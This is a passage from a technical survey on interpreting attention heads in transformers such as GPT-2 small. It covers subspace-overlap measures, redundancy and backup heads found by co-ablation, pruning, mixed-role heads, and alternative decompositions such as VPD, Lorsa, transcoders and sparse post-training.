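The simplest way to measure overlap between two heads is to list each head's ten highest-scoring key tokens for the same query and count the tokens that appear in both lists. Two random lists of ten from GPT-2's vocabulary would share 0.002 tokens on average, so one shared token is far more than expected by chance.

Chance is too low a baseline, though, because general preferences for certain keys can inflate the overlap unless the tables are centred. The overlap between heads with different labels, such as L0H4 and L0H0, is a fairer baseline. It also makes sense to use only queries with high row variance in both heads, because the order of the keys means little when their scores are nearly equal.

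Similar lists of keys show only that two heads attend to similar tokens. Name movers and negative name movers both attend to names but have opposite effects on the output, so identifying a shared role also requires comparing the heads' OV tables. The evidence that L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7 are redundant covers only what they attend to.

### Comparing weight subspaces

Another approach compares the parts of the residual stream that two heads use. Each of a head's four matrices picks out a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream. For O, this contains the directions the head can write to, and for Q, K and V, the directions it can read from. The Projection Kernel measures how much two such subspaces overlap:

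PK = Σ cos²θᵢ = ‖UᵀU′‖²

The 64 angles θᵢ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of U′ do the same for the other. ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

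The result is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If they share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 10. For two random subspaces of this size, it averages about 5.3 (64² / 768), with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

Elhage and colleagues had earlier proposed the Composition Score to measure how much a later head uses an earlier head's output:

CS = ‖AB‖ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

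A is the earlier head's OV matrix and B is the later head's QK or OV matrix. The Composition Score gives more weight to directions with large singular values, while the Projection Kernel weights all directions in a subspace equally.

An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose an earlier head writes with strength 10 along direction a and strength 1 along direction b. Two later heads each read two directions:

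| | Strength along a | Strength along b | Strength along c | Projection Kernel | Composition Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Second reader | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.14 |

The second reader uses the same two directions as the writer, so its Projection Kernel is the highest possible, but it mostly reads the direction in which the writer is weak. The first reader shares only one direction with the writer, but that direction carries nearly all the signal.

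*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compared the two measures on GPT-2 small. Across all pairs of an earlier and a later head, the measures ranked pairs similarly, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. The choice of measure therefore matters most for the highest-scoring pairs, which are the ones a researcher would investigate.

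To find heads that share a role, the study compared matrices of the same type, such as the Q matrices of two heads, and checked whether heads in the same class from the Mary and John task overlapped more than other pairs. The Projection Kernel ranked a same-class pair above another pair about 81% of the time, compared with 79% for the Composition Score. The difference was clearer near the top of the ranking. Average precision, roughly the share of same-class pairs among those ranked highly, was 0.047 for the Projection Kernel and 0.013 for the Composition Score.

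Both figures are low because correct pairs are very rare. The induction heads, for example, form only 15 of the 10,296 pairs. A precision of 0.047 is well above chance, but most of the highly ranked pairs don't contain two heads from the same known class. Some may share a role that nobody has labelled, and others may use the same directions for different purposes. The Projection Kernel is therefore better for listing candidate pairs than for confirming that two heads do the same thing.

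This analysis led the researchers to L4H7, a head that others had overlooked. Its value matrix reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and its output matrix writes to directions that many later heads read. A separate test showed that L4H7 attends almost entirely to the current position. Its purpose is unclear, since the residual stream already carries information forward at each position.

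Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, objects that the Projection Kernel discards the strength of each direction, and uses the Composition Score instead. He also shows that random subspaces are a poor baseline. When he measured how earlier heads' outputs feed into later heads' keys in GPT-2 small, 89% of pairs were more than two standard deviations above or below the overlap expected from random subspaces. He therefore compared each pair with other trained pairs separated by the same number of layers. He found 1,051 unusually strong connections among 28,512 candidates, and the connected heads formed five groups.

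### Removing heads singly and together

Weights can show that two heads use similar directions, but only an intervention can show whether one can do the other's work. If Δ is the damage from removing a head or a set of heads, a simple measure for heads A and B is

ratio = Δ(A and B) / [Δ(A) + Δ(B)]

The following damage figures are invented:

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Ratio |
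|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head can almost replace the other | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| The heads contribute separately | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| B needs A's output, and the model needs B's | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |

A ratio well above 1 therefore suggests that the heads can replace each other. A ratio near 1 doesn't rule out a shared role, because two heads might both raise the logit of the same name without ever compensating for each other.

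The literature doesn't use the word "redundant" consistently. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), applies it to heads whose removal together has less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Removing two heads in layer 22 together changed the model's output by 0.004, while their separate effects added up to 0.019. The paper concludes that these heads can substitute for each other. But at least one of the separate effects must be 0.0095 or more, so removing both heads changed the output less than removing that one alone. If the heads were substitutes, removing both would change the output more than removing either one, so it is more likely that they partly counteract each other.

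Whether heads appear redundant also depends on how damage is measured. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, in cases where the picture conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads that favour the learned answer often changed the model's choice. In 85.5% of the cases where it did, removing any one of those heads alone left the choice unchanged. This doesn't by itself show redundancy, because each single removal still reduced the learned answer's lead. If an answer leads by 3 points and five heads contribute 1 point each, no single removal will change the answer, even if the other heads don't compensate. In PaliGemma 3B, single removals all failed to change the choice in only 35.3% of such cases, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

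Richard Wang tested one of his five groups, which contains 30 heads, by ablating its heads together. He gave GPT-2 small a sequence of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better the model predicted the copy. Mean-ablating the whole group removed 94.7% of this improvement, while mean-ablating only its five induction heads removed 60.8%. Ablating random groups with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed about 2%.

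Removing any one of the other 25 heads had almost no effect, so they must be partly redundant. Some may be interchangeable sources of information that induction heads use, so this redundancy doesn't mean that all 25 are hidden induction heads.

### Pruning studies from 2019

The first strong evidence of redundancy came from attempts to make models smaller. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a translation model and from BERT without retraining either model. The translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, has 96 heads. When they removed one head at a time, only eight of the removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it.

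They also tried keeping only the best head in a layer. Most layers worked about as well with one head as with 12 or 16. A major exception was the last layer of attention from the translation back to the source sentence. Reducing it to one head lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations, by at least 13.5 points, from about 36 for the full model.

Removing heads together from across the whole model reduced performance by much more than the sum of the losses from removing each head alone. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply when they removed more.

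Voita and colleagues removed a larger share of heads by continuing to train the model during pruning. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a learned gate and added a penalty for every open gate, so training closed the gates of heads that lowered the training loss by less than the penalty. On one English–Russian dataset, they closed 38 of 48 gates and the BLEU score fell by only 0.15. On a dataset of film subtitles, they kept four heads and the score fell by 0.25.

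The removed heads may have been useful despite these figures, because the remaining heads could learn to take over their work. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had a head for every role the researchers had identified. When they pruned further, some heads that had attended only to neighbouring words also began to follow grammatical relations, and so became mixed heads.

A head with a clear role isn't necessarily important. Kadem and Zheng report that some heads with easily described attention patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical.

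Recent work uses these differences to reduce the computation models need. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that only a few heads in each layer of a 1.7-billion-parameter model contributed much to retrieving facts from long texts. They kept ordinary attention for those heads and gave the rest linear attention, which needs less computation on long inputs but retrieves details less precisely. After further training, a version with ordinary attention in one head out of eight matched the long-text performance of a design that kept it in one layer out of four. As in the earlier pruning work, the other components could adapt during the further training.

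### Backup heads

The eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small contribute little to predicting " Mary" until the three name movers are ablated.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backup heads compensate. In the intact model, the right name's logit was 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing all three name movers reduced this difference only to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

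Single ablations understate the roles of both name movers and backup heads. Removing a name mover does little damage because other heads compensate, and removing a backup does little because it wasn't contributing much. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head under any measure applied to heads one at a time in the intact model.

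Their solution is to remove the main heads first and see which other heads become more important:

score(u) = effect of removing u without the main heads − effect of removing u with them

The effect is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities. Ranking the heads of GPT-2 small by this score placed a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best measure based on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, so the score depends on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model is disrupted.

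They also checked that the heads they found were compensating for the missing name movers. After removing the name movers, they held the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs so that these heads couldn't respond. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight known backups instead. The published list of backups may therefore miss some heads that compensate.

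The score works less well as a general detector. It agreed with independent measurements of compensation in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Heads can also compensate for a removed head without sharing its role. According to *Copy Suppression*, the name movers' output normally makes the backups attend less to the name. When the name movers are removed, the backups attend to the name more and copy it. The negative name movers also compensate, by suppressing the name less, but they don't take on the name movers' role.

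LayerNorm can produce a similar effect without any head changing its behaviour. If removing a head makes the final residual stream vector shorter, LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, which magnifies every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that this rescaling accounts for part of the compensation in several families of models, and that small sets of MLP neurons account for some of the rest. On ordinary text, the compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

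Backups also make full coverage harder, because labels that describe the intact model may not predict its behaviour when part of it is missing. Gong and colleagues compared how the full model and a partial model made of labelled heads respond to losing the name movers. The gap between the two responses was 0.47 when the partial model excluded the backups and 0.30 when it included the complete published set of heads. Adding their own eight top-ranked heads to the version without backups reduced the gap to 0.24. Another selection method reduced it to 0.18, but removing the heads it chose had effects much less like those of removing the known backups. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the heads were correctly chosen and labelled.

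### The line-width head

To detect a mixed head, one has to show that its behaviours are different from the head's point of view, not just from a reader's. Luger and colleagues did this for a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had studied the head because it helps the model keep track of how long a line of text is. On ordinary text, they found that it does three things:

- At a line break, it attends to the previous line break, which helps to measure the line's width.
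- In a year such as 1776, it attends from "776" to "1".
- In a long word such as "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

Different tokens can still produce similar queries and keys, so the head might be using the same computation for all three behaviours. To check, the researchers collected the pairs of tokens where the head wrote most strongly and recorded its query, key and output vectors for each pair. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets of vectors, the line breaks, years and words formed separate clusters. The labels for the pairs came from simple rules about the tokens, so this separation was not built into the analysis.

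This is good evidence of a mixed head, particularly because the three behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers examined. It isn't conclusive, because the clusters could differ along directions that have little effect on the attention score. In another head, the analysis could also miss real differences, since it keeps only a few directions. A stricter test would split the head into three and check that the parts together reproduce the original.

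The clusters support treating years and split words as separate roles for this head. Without them, the head could easily be described as having only two roles, because a year split into two tokens looks much like a split word, and "attends to the beginning of a split unit" would cover both. The features that the head uses for years also support the separation. When the researchers looked for other features that interact strongly with a year feature through the head's query and key weights, they found only features about years.

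Even a clearly separate behaviour can have unexpected limits, such as this head's cut-off at 1986 for years.

Later layers may be able to distinguish a mixed head's behaviours from its output alone, because a head can write along many directions and can use different ones for years and line breaks. An MLP neuron always writes along a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need the output of other neurons to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues haven't established whether later layers can distinguish the line-width head's behaviours from its output alone.

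### The answer-selection head

The head in Haiku that earlier work linked to multiple-choice questions is harder to classify. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud with no clusters. The head always copies something from the token it attends to, but the features that determine its attention vary with the task. On a multiple-choice question, a feature for being about to give an answer interacts with a feature for the correct answer. When the model classifies the sentiment of a text or continues a dialogue, entirely different features are active.

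The head may therefore have many narrow roles that happen to follow the same pattern, though Luger and colleagues consider a single broad role more likely. To look for evidence, they multiplied the feature for a correct answer by the head's key weights and searched for other features that gave a similar result. The closest matches also marked content as relevant, but in other kinds of text. These features are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, so the head's weights make them similar.

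That favours one broad role, since a head with many separate roles would be less likely to treat the features alike. Some unrelated features will end up close together whenever a matrix reduces the number of dimensions, but they are unlikely to all share a theme by chance. The researchers examined only a few examples, though, so the question remains open.

The same uncertainty affects counts of mixed heads, because a head with one broad role can appear to have several if a researcher tests only narrow ones. This includes the shares of heads that MAPS found in several categories.

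### Why roles overlap

Some of the overlap may come from how heads are labelled. In the Mary and John task, duplicate-token heads attend to the earlier "John", while induction heads attend to the word after it. Both give later heads the information that the name is a repeat, so they share a role if labels describe what heads contribute to the task, but not if labels describe attention. But relabelling can't explain why the backup name movers become active when the name movers are removed.

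One function may also be spread over several heads, so that none of them can be understood alone. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed case in a real language model. The word-completing heads in GPT-2's first layer are not an example, because each has a recognisable role by itself.

Kadem and Zheng suggest that redundancy makes a model robust, since it can keep working if a component fails. Training would favour this only if components failed during training. GPT-2's training did include dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero, but this removes scattered values and not whole heads. The compensation that Rushing and Nanda observed also seems too erratic to be a purpose-built safety mechanism. They leave the cause open and discuss the idea that each layer refines a running prediction. Later layers would then correct the gap left by a missing head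 as they correct any other error.

A simpler explanation is that the model has more heads than it needs. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that, for a task that involves recognising relations, performance depends mainly on the total number of key dimensions across all heads. Dividing these dimensions among several heads reduces interference between relations, but giving each head too few limits what it can represent. This would explain why heads specialise and why removing some is often safe.

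Heads that are unnecessary after training may still have been useful during it. Voita and colleagues trained models from scratch with the same small number of heads that had survived pruning, and these models performed worse than the pruned ones. In one case, the pruned model scored 29.06 BLEU and the one trained from scratch scored 28.56. Michel and colleagues found that in the first two passes through the training data, all the heads of a small translation model were about equally important. By the tenth pass, many had become dispensable.

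Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, describe a similar sequence in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The input is a list of random vectors, one of which contains an extra signal, and the model must output that vector. Each head assigns attention weights to the vectors, and the model averages the results over all heads. The heads first learn the average signal together, then separate and learn its other components, starting with the strongest.

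In this model, redundant heads do lasting harm. Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, so a head that can't recognise the signal in a particular input still has to attend to something. When the vectors are long, the expected error per entry is

error = Σⱼ (tⱼ − āⱼ)²

where tⱼ is 1 for the correct vector and 0 for the others, and āⱼ is the average weight that the heads give to vector j. Suppose there are five vectors and four heads. Three heads attend only to the correct vector, and the fourth gives each vector a weight of 0.2. The average weight on the correct vector is 0.8 and on each of the others 0.05, so the error is 0.2² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.05. Without the fourth head it would be zero.

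Multiplying each head's output by a fixed learned number doesn't solve the problem, because a head may be useful for one input and useless for the next. Sagitova and colleagues show that the error can be much smaller if a head's weights can sum to less than one, which lets it switch off for some inputs. The error falls to the theoretical minimum if the heads share a single normalisation and there are enough of them for the possible signals. Heads that share a normalisation also tend to learn one signal component each, whereas heads with ordinary softmax tend to learn a combination.

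Unlike GPT-2, this model has one layer, no output matrices and no residual stream, and it gives every head's output equal weight. A GPT-2 head can write very little when it attends to certain tokens, and it may do this by attending to the first position. Even among solvable models, redundancy isn't always harmful. Sagitova and colleagues note that the effect of redundant heads eventually disappears in similar models that learn linear regression from examples in the input.

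## Using units other than the head, or training for cleaner heads

If one head can have several roles and several heads can share a role, the head may be the wrong unit to label. Some researchers divide the trained model into different units without changing it, while others change the training to make heads easier to tell apart. A description in new units may misrepresent the original model, and a description of a retrained model may be accurate but apply only to that model.

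### Splitting the weights into rank-one pieces

Parameter decomposition breaks up the weight matrices themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), developed mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire. It approximates each matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces:

xW ≈ Σ (x · v_c) u_c

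Each piece measures how much of one direction, v_c, the input contains and writes that amount along another direction, u_c. Unlike singular vectors, these directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. VPD chooses the pieces by their effect on the model's output:

1. Give each matrix more pieces than it is likely to need, plus a remainder that makes the total equal the original weights exactly.
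2. For every token in a training text, have a second network estimate each piece's causal importance g. A value of 0 means that the piece can go without affecting the output, and 1 means that it has to stay.
3. Multiply each piece by g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1. Pieces with g = 1 stay intact, while pieces with g = 0 can take any strength from zero to full.
4. Choose the values of r in two ways: at random, and with an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the values that change the model's output most.
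5. Adjust the pieces and the second network so that the output stays close to the original in both cases. Penalise high importance, so that few pieces count as necessary for any input, and penalise pieces that are important very often.

Without step 4, a decomposition could have a separate piece for every training text, with each piece reproducing the model's output on its own text and all the others marked as unimportant there. Running only that text's piece would then give perfect results, but the pieces would be a lookup table with no relation to how the model works. The adversary prevents this by switching some of the other pieces back on, which ruins the output. It also exposes pairs of pieces that cancel out, because removing only one of them changes the result.

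An earlier method used random ablation alone. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied it to a toy model of induction with six query, key and value matrices. Five of the matrices needed only one piece each, and the sixth used 11. Bushnaq and colleagues found random ablation insufficient for language models, because an adversary could still find combinations of ablations that made the output worse than random.

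### Attention behaviours that cross heads

VPD was applied to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers, six heads per layer and rotary position embeddings. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces ended up in use, and on average 205 of them were important at any one position.

The second layer, numbered 1, uses 15 query pieces, 48 key pieces, 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces. No query or key piece belongs to a single head. Most have some weight in all six, though this alone is weak evidence that the heads work together. To see what the pieces do, one can write a head's attention score as a sum over pairs of a query piece c and a key piece d:

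sʰ = Σ (x · v_c)(y · v_d)(u_cʰ R u_dʰᵀ)

Here x and y are the vectors at the query and key positions, u_cʰ is the part of u_c that belongs to head h, and R is the rotation for the distance between the positions. This layer has 720 possible pairs (15 × 48), and the same pair can contribute to several heads.

L1H1 in this model would normally be labelled a "previous-token head", since it gives the previous token about 60% of its attention. Other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, though less strongly. Much of this behaviour comes from one pair, query piece 316 and key piece 329, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Their interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Ablating query piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them much. Ablating any other query piece had no distinguishable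 effect.

Query piece 316 also directs attention to the previous boundary in the text when paired with key piece 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common connecting words. L1H0 and L1H5 attend a few tokens back, while L1H4 attends much further back. Ablating piece 316 therefore disrupts two behaviours, so a query-key pair is a better unit than a single piece. In a more specific test, removing only the contribution of pieces 316 and 329 from the scores also eliminated the attention to recent tokens.

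The heads share this attention behaviour but seem to divide up the information they carry. The directions they read from overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues call this pattern weak, and suggest that several heads let the layer carry more information than one head could.

A third behaviour links a form of "to be" to an earlier "it". Query piece 308 responds to "is", "was" and other linking verbs such as "seems", and key piece 218 responds to "it". Their interaction is strong in L1H3, weak in L1H5 and almost absent in other heads. Piece 308 is active on most linking verbs but is usually important only after words such as "it", "there" or "here", so it is typically unimportant in "she is". The detector is crude, since a verb late in a passage can attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

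The new units can be redundant or mixed, just as heads can. Key piece 485 responds to "there", "here" and "it", so its pairing with piece 308 partly duplicates piece 218. Another piece, in the first layer's MLP, is active both on text about women and in scientific contexts.

### How well the pieces reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the prediction loss with different sets of pieces running. The last column shows the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

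| Pieces running | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with non-zero importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Together, the pieces are almost equivalent to the model, but the ones marked as important account for much less of its ability. A loss increase of 0.23 means about 26% higher perplexity.

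The adversary can also still do serious damage. It found ablations that moved the output away from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320. Perfect resistance may not be desirable, because thousands of unused pieces each add a little noise that normally cancels out, and an adversary could create a large error by removing only the pieces whose noise is negative. The researchers don't know how much resistance is enough.

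Their test on the words "The princess lost" shows why the adversary matters. The model gives " her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. When they searched without an adversary for a small set of pieces that could make this prediction, they found six, which formed a neat explanation. Some carry femaleness forward from "princess", and others predict a pronoun after the verb. The six pieces gave " her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's, but adversarial ablation of the supposedly irrelevant pieces reduced it to less than 0.0005. Searching again with an adversary produced a set of 150 pieces, which gave " her" a probability of 0.443 under attack.

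Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same weakness in much of the published work that finds circuits by ablation, and many of those circuits are made of heads. A few heads may be enough to produce an answer without being a full account of how the model produces it.

VPD also requires a lot of compute. Based on the dimensions in the paper, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, adapted the approach to larger models, including one with 8 billion parameters. They link each piece to a feature of the model's activity and train the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the output of the whole model.

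To compare readability, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four texts that activate one piece and one that activates a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% with VPD's, which is no better than guessing. The comparison covers only one matrix per model, and VPD needs careful tuning for each new model, so the gap may overstate the difference between the methods. They also left out VPD's ablation requirements after finding that these had mixed or negative effects. Their pieces are therefore easier to read in large models but were not required to pass the test that VPD uses to rule out lookup tables.

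### Replacing each layer with thousands of narrow heads

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) keeps the idea of a head but makes each one much narrower. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained wide replacement layers to reproduce the outputs of the attention layers in Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads of a layer. Each one reads a single number from each position and writes along a single direction:

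zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ · v)
output at position i = zᵢ o

The aᵢⱼ are attention weights, v is the direction the head reads, and o is the direction it writes. At each position, only the 64 heads with the largest z contribute to the layer's output.

Many Lorsa heads look like narrower versions of known heads. One performs induction only for the word "you", a function that Pythia splits almost equally between L5H0 and L5H7. In Llama, three heads together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

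In automated tests of readability, Lorsa heads did about as well as sparse autoencoder features. They scored significantly higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3.

The main problem is that many Lorsa heads share the same attention pattern. He and colleagues wanted each head's queries and keys to be one-dimensional too, but reducing their dimension made the replacement layers much less accurate. They kept the original 64 dimensions and made groups of 64 Lorsa heads share the same query and key weights, so the 6,000 heads in a Pythia layer have only 96 different attention patterns. Each group is nearly an ordinary head whose output has 64 directions that can switch on and off separately.

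Most of the heads were inactive. The layers' errors resembled those of sparse autoencoders, which suggests that both methods miss some of the same structure. Early attempts also failed to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers the way previous-token and induction heads do. Each replacement layer needs eight times as many parameters as the original.

Redundancy also remains. Three of the example heads in layer 6 of Pythia have the same automatic label, "Abbreviations in parentheses". They may differ in ways the label doesn't capture, but so may the word-completing heads in GPT-2.

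### Mixing the patterns of existing heads

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that they had tried a similar replacement layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the team couldn't get the training to work well. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe this attempt and a simpler method, the multitoken transcoder, which borrows attention patterns from the original heads:

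1. An encoder turns the vector at each position into the strengths of a small number of features.
2. Each feature has a fixed set of loadings, one for each head in the layer, which determine how to mix the heads' attention patterns. The mixed pattern carries the feature to later positions.
3. A decoder turns the features that arrive at a position into a prediction of the layer's output.

If fⱼ is a feature's strength at position j, the amount arriving at position i is

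Σⱼ (Σₕ ℓₕ aʰᵢⱼ) fⱼ

where ℓₕ is the loading on head h and aʰᵢⱼ is that head's attention weight. Loadings can be negative. Some features add the value at the current token and subtract the value at the previous one, so they respond to changes between the two.

The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction.

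Restricting every feature to a single head required two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. It also made features attend more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence that some functions are spread over several heads. A feature that can use any mix of heads will almost always fit at least as well as one limited to a single head, so the evidence is the size of the gap and the increase in attention between seemingly unrelated tokens.

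The transcoder can't explain why a head attends where it does, because it takes the attention patterns as given. The team tried to explain these patterns by learning paired features for queries and keys. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the method's performance, and adding more didn't help. The team presented all these results as preliminary, comparable to what a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

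### Retraining a model to attend less

Sparse post-training changes the model so that each head uses far fewer connections between tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give every pair of positions a gate that is either open or closed. The chance that it is open depends on the ordinary attention score:

P(open) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sᵢⱼ))

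A closed gate sets the attention weight to zero after the softmax. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the limit and eases when it is above.

For GPT-2 small, the loss limit was 3.50, slightly above the original loss of 3.48. The retrained model used 0.22% of its possible connections, or fewer than ten per head in a text of 64 tokens. For OLMo-7B, a larger open model, the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29 and 0.44% of connections remained. These increases in loss raise perplexity by roughly 2% for GPT-2 small and 4% for OLMo-7B.

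The heads that copy text became easier to identify. When a prompt repeated a string of letters, reproducing 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right next letter took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. The other tasks tested also took fewer heads in the sparse models, though sometimes only by a factor of 1.4.

The same head could appear in the sets for several tasks, so a smaller set for each task doesn't mean that each head has only one role. The sets also only had to pass an ordinary ablation test, so the warning from the princess example applies to them. GPT-2 was retrained on texts of only 64 tokens, so the results give little information about heads that connect distant parts of a document.

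The gates would make token-token scores read from the weights easier to compare across queries. In ordinary attention, the effect of a score of 5 depends on the other scores. Here, a score of 5 opens the gate 99.3% of the time and a score of −5 opens it 0.7% of the time, whatever the other scores are. But terms that depend only on the query no longer cancel, since they affect the gates. The six terms in GPT-2's first-layer score would become nine, including one constant.

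### Building a model with separate heads

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) separates heads from the start of training. It splits the residual stream into two parts whose sum replaces the usual vector. In the standard version, attention writes only to the token stream and the MLPs write only to the context stream.

They also restrict how heads exchange information. Each head has its own section of the stream. With independent mixing, a head's value and output matrices can use only that section. With Kronecker mixing, heads can exchange whole sections, each multiplied by a single number, so a six-by-six table describes every exchange between six heads. Queries and keys still read the entire stream in every version, so the restriction applies only to the information heads carry, not to where they attend.

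The researchers trained models of about 29 million parameters on school teaching materials:

| Restriction | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker mixing in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent mixing in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent mixing in attention and MLPs | 2.62 | 7.9% |

These percentages correspond to larger increases in perplexity, of about 6%, 8% and 22%. They also leave out the effect of splitting the stream, because the unrestricted model in this table already has two streams. In a separate comparison, with a different vocabulary and less training, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67.

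To test for specialisation, Kerce and Fox counted how often each head's strongest attention from a pronoun or description went to the word it referred to. With independent mixing in attention, head L4H3 did so 48.3% of the time. In the unrestricted model, several heads shared this ability, each scoring 25% to 30%. The difference is clear, but L4H3 still missed more than half the time. The test also measures only attention, so it doesn't show what else L4H3 does.

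Models with more heads had more distinct average attention patterns. On a scale from 0 to 1, distinctness rose from 0.42 with 4 heads to 0.85 with 16, and the loss fell slightly, from 2.86 to 2.80. However, heads with different average patterns can still each have several roles. The six-head Kronecker model has a loss of 2.84 in this comparison but 2.48 in the table above, although the paper describes the same vocabulary and number of passes through the data. That gap is larger than any increase in loss the researchers report, so those increases need confirmation.

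### How the approaches compare

The studies measured readability with different tests on different models, so the methods can't be ranked by their results. It is easier to compare what each method's labels would describe and whether one could still read a relation between tokens from the weights.

| Approach | What the label describes | Reading a token relation |
|---|---|---|
| VPD | Parts of the original weights | Possible for each pair of query and key pieces |
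| Lorsa | A replacement for each attention layer | Simple for outputs, but attention still has 64 dimensions |
| Multitoken transcoders | A replacement that borrows attention patterns | Possible for outputs only |
| Sparse post-training | A retrained version of the model | Possible, with more terms |
| Dual-Stream | A new model | Exact for outputs in one version |

VPD is closest to the original model because its pieces and remainder add up to the original weights. It also makes token relations unusually compact. A head's full table has billions of entries, but for one pair of pieces, two lists of tokens contain the same information, one along the query direction and one along the key direction. After the first layer, the lists would still need effective embeddings, and in a rotary model the strength of the relation changes with distance.

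In the version of the Dual-Stream design that never updates the token stream, every head in every layer reads its values from the original token embeddings. A table from attended tokens to outputs is therefore exact and needs no effective embeddings. Freezing the stream made almost no further difference to the loss (2.66 compared with 2.67). It doesn't make it easier to describe where heads attend, because queries and keys also read the context stream.

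The retrained models have a basic drawback for anyone who wants to understand GPT-2 itself, because a role found in sparse GPT-2 is only a possible role in the original. They make more sense for a developer who can accept slightly worse predictions in exchange for a model that is easier to inspect.

### The case for keeping the head

Heads are defined by the architecture, which gives them a practical advantage over every learned unit. Anyone with the weights of GPT-2 small will find the same 144 heads, and the heads' outputs add up exactly to the output of the attention layers. The pieces that VPD finds depend on its penalty settings. Finding them also takes a long training run, whereas computing a row of a head's token-token table takes one multiplication.

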